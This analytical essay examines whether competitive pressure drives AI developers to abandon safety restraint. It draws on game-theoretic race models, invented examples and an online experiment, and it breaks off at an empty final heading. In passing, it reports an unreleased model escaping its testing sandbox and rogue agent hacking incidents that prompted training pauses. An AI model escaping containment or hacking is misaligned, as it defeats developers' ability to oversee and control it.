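# Competitive pressure, the abandonment of safety restraint in AI development, and the responsibility of whoever abandons it first

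## Restraint, defection and who counts as first

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, compete for customers, investors and staff. Many of the people who run them also warn that their systems could do grave harm if built carelessly. Careful work is slower, so a company that takes its own warnings seriously seems to lose market position. Executives often add that this sacrifice would achieve little, because a rival would build the same system soon afterwards. Economists and moral philosophers have long asked whether this kind of claim is true, and whether it would excuse anything if it were.

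OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

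The example raises the causal question of whether competition leads developers to drop safety restraint, or whether they drop it for other reasons and cite their rivals afterwards. It also raises the moral questions of whether "if I don't, someone else will" justifies or excuses dropping it, and whether the first developer to break a shared restraint bears more responsibility than those that follow.

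Whether competition caused a company to drop a safeguard and how wrong it was to do so are separate questions. Pressure explains many acts that it does not excuse. A haulier whose competitors overload their lorries has a reason to overload his own, but the court will still fine him. Finding that competition played no part would not settle the moral question either. Suppose a company drops a safeguard out of impatience, without thinking of its rivals, while three of them are ready to do the same. Competition did not cause the decision, but someone else would still have made it, and anyone who thinks that this fact lessens the wrong in other cases has to accept that it does so here too.

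### What restraint consists of and what it costs

Restraint means holding back the training, release or use of a model for the sake of safety, and giving something up by doing so. A company that postpones a model because its chips have not arrived is not exercising restraint, because safety is not the reason for the delay.

The plainest form of restraint is to delay training. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. A developer can also finish a model but not release it. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that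 had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Withholding such a model keeps it from attackers, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic now limits that use too, Gangwar reports, by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future models.

A developer may also make its next step depend on a safeguard rather than a date. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits, measured partly by how well a model predicts text. They would not cross any of these limits until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

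What a developer loses through restraint is hard to measure. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its six-week pause in pretraining and will make up part of the delay. The article also reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making the models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are moving too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, and outsiders have some reason to be suspicious. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in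 public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

A company that holds back may also lose influence over its rivals. Amodei thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, because they copy its published safety methods and lose recruits to it when they don't match its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead, so a company that falls behind through caution loses some of its power to make others cautious. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that a company further back can still influence others, though less strongly. Both concessions matter because they limit how much the argument can justify. Without them, the more good a company believes it does by leading, the more restraint it can justify abandoning.

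A restraint is unilateral if a developer keeps it whatever its rivals do. It is shared if several developers observe it, each partly because the others do, whether by agreement or by known practice. Developers that hold back at the same time do not necessarily share a restraint. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its own pause within weeks, after two incidents, at least one of them involving a Claude model. Each company had its own reason to pause. Unless each also held back partly because the other did, the restraint was not shared, and neither could betray the other by resuming training.

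To defect is to stop observing a shared restraint while others still observe it. The term comes from game theory and does not imply blame. The first defector is the first developer to do this, and a follower is a developer that drops the restraint later, at least partly because another has dropped it. A developer that never joined is neither. The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to Pachocki's limits, so a company that trained past them now would not be defecting.

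### Two games

Game theorists study such situations with small models in which each player chooses a move and the result depends on everyone's choices. In this model, each of two developers can either show restraint or defect. The numbers represent how much a developer values each outcome, considering everything it cares about, including safety.

The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

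| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains itself, the developer gets 3 for restraint and 5 for defection. If the rival defects, the developer gets 0 for restraint and 1 for defection. Defection gives the developer more in both cases, so it strictly dominates restraint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) puts it. The rival reasons the same way, and both end with 1 when they could have had 3. Each can make this decision from its own payoffs, without knowing what the other wants.

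Trusting the rival does not make restraint the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and defection is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defection is better by 1 + *p*, so the gain from defecting grows as the rival becomes more likely to restrain itself.

The assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, differs only in that each developer prefers joint restraint to gaining a lead over a restrained rival.

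| Assurance game | Rival restrains itself | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best reply to restraint is restraint (4 against 3), and the best reply to defection is defection (1 against 0), so neither choice dominates and the game has two stable outcomes. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If a player expects the other to show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and defection is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* exceeds one half.

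The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. If being the only one to show restraint were worth −3 instead of 0, because the company that falls behind is ruined, the developer would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. More rivals also make restraint harder to justify. If there are four, and any one of them can spoil the result by defecting, the developer needs all four to hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 84 per cent likely to do so for the chance of all four holding back to reach one half.

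Public statements about the frontier developers' position fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Axios called it "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. In both games, however, joint restraint beats joint defection and lone restraint is the worst outcome. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies by Fortune's count (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). That pressure also exists in the assurance game for any developer that doubts that its rivals will hold back. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause". He is in effect setting *p*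 close to zero, and at zero defection is the better choice in both games.

The games differ in whether a developer would rather get ahead of a rival that holds back or hold back too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that highly general AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. This is one reason to expect the first preference, since careless developers may finish first and collect the prize.

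Winning looks less valuable to those who consider the dangers of the race itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which analyses rivalry between states, bases its case for a trust dilemma on three of these dangers: a frightened rival may attack, the winner may lose control of the AI it has built, and the few people who do control it may escape every democratic check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection. It grants that advocates of racing picture a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overrate the gains from winning and overlook how racing provokes opponents to race as well.

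Only part of this argument about states applies to companies. Loss of control would hurt a company as much as a country, but companies do not attack each other's data centres, and a lead brings them revenue immediately. The payoff tables may also differ between companies or from year to year.

Asking developers does not reliably reveal their preferences either. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This comes close to a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that binds only if a stated condition holds, though "we expect" is weaker than "we will". Taken at face value, it expresses the preferences of the assurance game, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even after verifying a rival's restraint. But such a player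 would also have good reason to write the same sentence, because it gains when its rivals hold back, whatever it intends to do itself.

The difference matters for blame because the two games give a developer different motives to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains it 2 points if its rival is restrained (5 instead of 3) and saves it 1 point if its rival defects (1 instead of 0), so advantage and fear both favor defection. In the assurance game, defecting against a restrained rival loses a point, which leaves fear as the only motive. A developer that defects there gives up its own best outcome because it expects its rival to defect. How much blame it deserves depends on whether the fear was reasonable, whether the developer tried to check it, and whether its own conduct had given the rival cause for the same fear. Fear is not necessarily the more innocent motive. In *Superintelligence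 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials who dread falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### Five acts that look alike

Suppose a developer promises not to train above a certain scale until outside auditors have checked its safeguards, then trains above that scale without an audit. Quite different events could have led to this.

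If the promise was still in force, the developer broke it and wronged whoever had relied on it, whatever its rivals were doing. If the developer first amended its policy and gave notice, it did not break the policy it then had. Critics can then object only that it should not have made the change, or that it had presented the original promise as firmer than a policy open to revision. Critics and defenders of Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 disagree partly about this point. The promise may also have contained an escape clause that lets the company relax its restraint when a rival proceeds without comparable safeguards. A developer that uses the clause keeps its word, provided that the rival really has done so, and any dispute is then about the evidence and who gets to assess it.

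A developer that never joined the restraint made no promise, so it cannot defect. It may still act wrongly, since an unaudited model carries the same risk whether or not its developer had offered an audit. A follower is a developer that observed the restraint and gave it up at least partly because another had. A company that had already decided to drop its audits and happened to act second is therefore not a follower.

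One act can fit more than one of these descriptions. A follower may break a promise by following, if its promise made no exception for rivals. A company that properly amends its policy may still be the first defector. Breaking a promise and defecting first are therefore separate charges that need separate evidence.

### Three companies and the question of who began it

Even with the terms defined, who counts as "first" depends on the restraint and the starting date chosen. Three invented companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, illustrate this. In January all three withhold models with strong hacking abilities from the public, each partly because the others do. Ash and Birch also share a second restraint, under which neither starts a large training run without an outside audit. Cedar has never taken part in the audits.

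| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Cedar releases a model with strong hacking abilities |
| April | Birch announces that it will stop its audits in July |
| May | Ash starts a large run without an audit and cites Birch's announcement |
| July | Birch starts a large run without an audit |

Ash, Birch and Cedar can each truthfully say that another company abandoned restraint first, because the answer depends on which restraint is counted and how its end is dated. Cedar was first on releases, in March, but it had no audits to abandon. Birch was the first to announce that it was dropping audits, though Ash was the first to actually stop them.

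On the definitions above, Ash is the first defector from the audits, because defection means ceasing to observe a restraint and Birch was still observing it in May. For the same reason, Ash is not a follower. Birch is neither a defector nor a follower, even though its announcement set off the collapse. It did not defect, because no one else was keeping up the audits by July, and it did not follow, because it had made its decision in April. That is a reason to treat the labels as a record of who did what and when, and to argue about responsibility separately. Ash can say that Birch's notice destroyed its confidence, which is a serious reply in an assurance game. Birch can answer that its notice gave Ash three months to change its mind, and that Ash waited only one before stopping its own audits.

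All this assumes that everyone can see the dates. If Birch had secretly run an unaudited model in February, it would have been the first defector, but outsiders would have blamed Ash until someone found out. Training happens inside a company's own systems, where rivals cannot watch it. For this reason, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to doing so without waiting for the others.

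## What game-theoretic models say about holding back in a race

Whether a developer only loses ground by holding back depends on how much danger it removes by slowing down, how badly it does if it comes second, how its rivals respond, and whether anyone can see what those rivals are doing. People who claim that it only loses ground seldom state their assumptions about these things, but anyone who builds a formal model must, so the models show which assumptions the claim needs. Modellers choose their numbers rather than measuring them in the real race, and different numbers can reverse the result.

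### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal statement of the problem. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so a team can raise its score by becoming more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and only that team builds its AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

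A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0, no matter who causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety level then follows in four steps.

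1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, which is the chance that its AI works.
3. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the second team gets from a rival's success.
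4. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. This is the highest safety level at which it still wins the race, so taking fewer precautions would add risk for no benefit.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. When the leader's safety level is 0.6, the second team's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.8, the second team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 by overtaking and only 0.4 by staying behind.

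In this model, a leader that takes more precautions than Δ/*e* loses the race, but its restraint can still make disaster less likely. Suppose there are only two teams and the leader insists on complete safety whatever the other does. The second team then needs to cut its own safety only to just under 0.7 to win, so the chance of disaster is about 30 per cent, lower than the 70 or 40 per cent that competition produced. Larger leads can reverse this. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, competition leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and the leader's insistence on complete safety would double it. A company that says its restraint would be pointless therefore has to show more than that it would lose the race.

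Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a larger μ means that skill matters more in comparison with carelessness. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
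| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows this also knows when cutting corners will help it win. This is weaker evidence than it seems against proposals such as Amodei's, which would let outsiders see how far each developer has got. The teams in the model choose once and cannot respond to each other. They can use information to decide when to take a risk, but they have no agreement that it could help them keep.

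### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds the option of waiting. Two states race to deploy a risky technology, and each can gain knowledge over time, from level 1 to level 3. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The choice between versions involves a safety-performance trade-off, because the more capable one is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so waiting may allow it to deploy a version that is both safe and effective.

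The state that is behind has the most reason to gamble. In the draft, winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is the state's enmity towards its rival. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Let *q* be the chance that deploying now ends the race, by victory or by disaster, and let *d* be the chance of disaster alone. Deploying is then worth −*d* − (1 − *q*)*e*, which is better than −*e* whenever *eq* is greater than *d*. If *q* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.11, a laggard with an enmity of 0.8 gambles, because *eq* is 0.16, but one with an enmity of 0.4 does not, because *eq* is only 0.08.

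The full model gives a similar result. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, or if it could live with its rival's victory. The dangerous laggard is hostile and close enough to win with a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so in these conditions a tied race is safer than one with a clear leader. A leader facing such a laggard may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The argument "better us than someone careless" is sound in this case, but it applies only to this kind of rival, and a company that relies on it should be able to explain why its rival fits the description.

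Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example, where enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if each attempt carries a risk below about 17 per cent. Just above that figure the laggard holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. Lowering the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore brings the laggard back into the race and raises the overall danger. Stafford and colleagues consider only the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real states could do worse. The result implies that developers cannot always substitute safety research for restraint, because a rival may then decide that a risky system is safe enough to use.

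### When a pause serves self-interest

The usual case against a pause is that racing is better for each state whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, test this for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables determine what each choice is worth:

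- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage. At 0 the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of an uncontrolled system, *C*, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far a lead or a sprint decides the outcome. The greater the uncertainty, the less either one helps.

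A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ.

Take two states that are level, with the winner taking everything (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82 per cent of the time. The paper's formulas then give a state these expected payoffs:

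| What the states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below about 1.59, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is between about 1.59 and 8.86, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, as in the assurance game. When *C* is above about 8.86, a state does better to pause even if its rival races. The claim that restraint only loses ground is therefore true in the first range, depends on trust between the states in the second, and is false in the third.

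A smaller prize makes pausing easier to justify. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.81 and 5.9. More uncertainty has the same effect. With *W* back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. A capability gap gives the two states different incentives. With σ back at 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. At a *C* of 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It stops only when *C* exceeds about 3.6.

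Allowing *C* to exceed 1 is mostly a change of scale from Armstrong and colleagues' model, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. Enmity in the older model is what a team loses if its rival wins safely, as a share of what it loses in a disaster. In the newer model that share is *W*/(1 + *C*), so a *C* of 1.59 with *W* at 1 amounts to an enmity of about 0.39. The models do differ in that a state in the newer one has only two options and cannot reduce its safety slightly. If it could, the moratorium would be weaker than the table suggests. When *C* is 3, a state that cut its safety from 1 to 0.98 while its rival paused would get about 0.506 instead of 0.5. The gain is tiny, but the rival has the same incentive, and each could go on cutting. Roussel and colleagues list the two-way choice among their model's limits, along with the restriction to two players and a single move.

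"Pause" is also a misleading term in this model, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would delay the benefits as well as the danger, and might not make the eventual system safe. Both differences make pausing look better in the model than it may be in practice.

It is uncertain how high governments consider *C* to be. The paper argues that their estimate is rising and cites expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that restates the argument for general readers, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

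Companies may have less reason to pause than states. If second place is worth nothing to shareholders, they lose no more money in a disaster that destroys the company than they would by losing the race. *C* is then close to 0, and the companies race. *C* is higher only if the people in charge care about harm to others or fear for their own lives.

Shareholders have more to lose from a disaster if the firm in second place still makes a profit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

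Whether the firms hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by breaking away. If it is high, even a selfish leader slows down. In between, racing and pacing (keeping development in step with safety) are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never will gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. If the rival would slow down too once it had caught up, the same first step would lead to lasting safety, which both firms prefer. So even when restraint leaves a firm worse off, the loss can be small, and a company that has never tried it may not know what its rival would have done.

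### Is it a race at all?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues from the assumptions of racing's advocates that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions count against racing. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose very fast, which is when control is hardest, and a system that could defeat every army would be deadly to its own makers if they lost control of it.

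The paper's figures imply two very different thresholds for how much a state must trust its rival before it should hold back. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (The printed table fits the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do so. In another example from the paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same.

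Advocates of racing can therefore accept that the situation is a trust dilemma and still race. The more confident they are that they can control the system, the more they will need to trust their rival before they hold back. A government that put its own risk at 2 per cent would need to be 98 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the risk of war should count as well as the risk of losing control. If racing also carried a 15 per cent risk of a ruinous war, its total risk would exceed the 20 per cent risk of holding back, and the imagined United States would do better not to build. The two sides disagree more about the size of these risks than about which game describes the situation.

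They also differ on whether the rival would hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials who rule out Chinese restraint trust China too little.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, argued in Time in 2023 that AI development is wrongly compared to an arms race. In a classic arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win, but in AI development the winner may be the AI. She compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might, and he thinks he would sprint more carefully than they would.

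His reasoning overlooks the possibility that both of them run. Suppose Bob's sprint has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the ice and the careful runner's has a 20 per cent chance. If both run, and the two risks are independent, the ice has a 44 per cent chance of breaking. The careful runner reduces the risk only if his running stops Bob from running. Armstrong and colleagues assume this kind of substitution, because the race in their model ends when one team wins. If several developers go on to build dangerous systems, each of them adds to the danger, even the most careful one.

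One reply is that whoever crosses first might be able to stop the rest, which is roughly what people hope for when they want a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first. This requires the ice to hold, the winner's lead to be large and lasting, and the winner to be willing to use that lead against the others. Grace also answers that people in such a situation need not treat Bob's decision as fixed, because they can talk, make commitments and ask governments to enforce them.

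### Repetition, decisive finishes and hidden cheating

Commitments are easier to keep when the same players meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a developer gets 3 for joint restraint, 5 for defecting alone and 1 when both defect. Suppose two developers play this game repeatedly, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever defects. Let *w* be the weight a developer gives the next round relative to the present one. If *w* is 0.8, a payoff of 1 in the next round counts as 0.8 now, and the same payoff a round later counts as 0.64.

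Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which holds when *w* is at least one half. A developer that cares enough about the future can therefore hold back for purely selfish reasons, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for their two firms. The threat of racing can sustain a safe pace whenever both firms prefer that pace to a joint race, unless racing is so dangerous that the threat is no longer credible.

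A decisive finish undermines the threat of retaliation. If both developers know which round is the last, neither can punish defection in it, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat can also fail when nobody knows the end date. Suppose that defecting has a chance *f* of winning the race for good, after which the winner gets 5 in every round and the loser cannot retaliate. Restraint then requires *w*(1 − *f*) to be at least one half. With a *w* of 0.8, restraint fails once *f* exceeds 37.5 per cent, and if *f* is more than one half, it fails however patient the developers are. Developers who believe that the first superintelligence will decide the race permanently thus have less reason to keep a bargain than equally patient and selfish developers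 who expect a long competition.

Hidden cheating also weakens the threat because it delays the punishment. If a developer can defect for *L* rounds before its rival finds out, it collects 5 in each round, and restraint pays only when *w* to the power of *L* is at least one half. At a *w* of 0.8, restraint still pays with a delay of three rounds but not four. Another weakness of a threat to race forever is that one false alarm would end the restraint permanently.

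In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees a new system only when the firm deploys it. A firm that races in secret until then gains a lead that its rival can never close, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. The lead grows with the delay before the rival finds out, and in the middle range of danger, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace if that delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend letting outside evaluators see systems before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model had no chance to respond to it. Visibility makes restraint easier to sustain when developers can punish a defection that they discover.

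Even good monitoring may work only for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two rival powers that agree to pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing. In its illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. A leader that pauses alone therefore still loses ground, but more slowly than its lead suggests. As the follower's computing power grows, a secret sprint would take less time, leaving the leader less time to respond. The two sides then need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually it costs more than the pause is worth to them. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two powers would have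 no reason to sign if it cost twice as much.

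## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

The models above assume that players find and make their best move. Experiments can test whether real people do so, and whether a rival's carelessness changes what they choose. Few experiments have been about AI. The most direct is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy.

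### A race for a two-pound prize

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then see each other's choice. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays a small sum. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 unit each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

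The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the average length is nine. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and players who tie share them. Each unit was worth 2 pence, so the prize was £2. Participants also received a flat £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 in bonuses.

Only a player who wins or ties for first can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The risk of a setback is a preset maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han ran three versions, with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

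Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, and one player always chooses Safe while the other always chooses Unsafe. The Safe player makes 9 steps and the Unsafe player 13.5. The winner's share of Unsafe rounds is 9/9, so its risk of losing everything is the full 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser's risk is zero. The winner has 121.6 units at stake (nine payments of 2.4 and the prize), while the loser keeps 5.4. The same arithmetic gives a player these expected earnings:

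| What the players do for nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It plays Unsafe, its rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| It plays Safe, its rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma and little reason to play Safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between steady Safe and steady Unsafe play is an assurance game.

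But players choose again in every round, so a player can betray a rival at much lower risk. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe can expect 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes with 9.5 steps to the rival's 9, takes the whole prize at one ninth of the maximum risk, and can expect about 109, 103 or 99 units in the three versions. If the rival answers with one Unsafe round of its own and both then go back to Safe, they tie. The first to break away can then expect only 59, 56 or 54 units, which in the two riskier versions is slightly less than it would have earned by always playing Safe.

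### How often people chose Unsafe

The experiment recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. From the second round on, those 338 participants chose Unsafe in 64.0 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The reported effect sizes imply a margin of error of about 4 or 5 percentage points on each figure.

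In a plan registered before they collected any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often in the 90 per cent version than in the 60 per cent version. People did not, although the sample is too small to rule out a difference of about 6 points in either direction. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted. The higher rate of Unsafe play in that version is barely statistically significant, and it may partly reflect who was playing. The researchers collected data for the three versions on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version but 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The differences between versions are no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

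Attitude to risk did not predict participants' choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. A single question about gambles is a crude measure of character, but the result counts against the idea that recklessness alone explains unsafe development.

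Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Measuring that would have required a version in which people developed alone, for the same payments and at the same risk. The data can show whether players with the same rules and risks chose differently depending on what their rival had done.

### Who breaks away, and what the other player does

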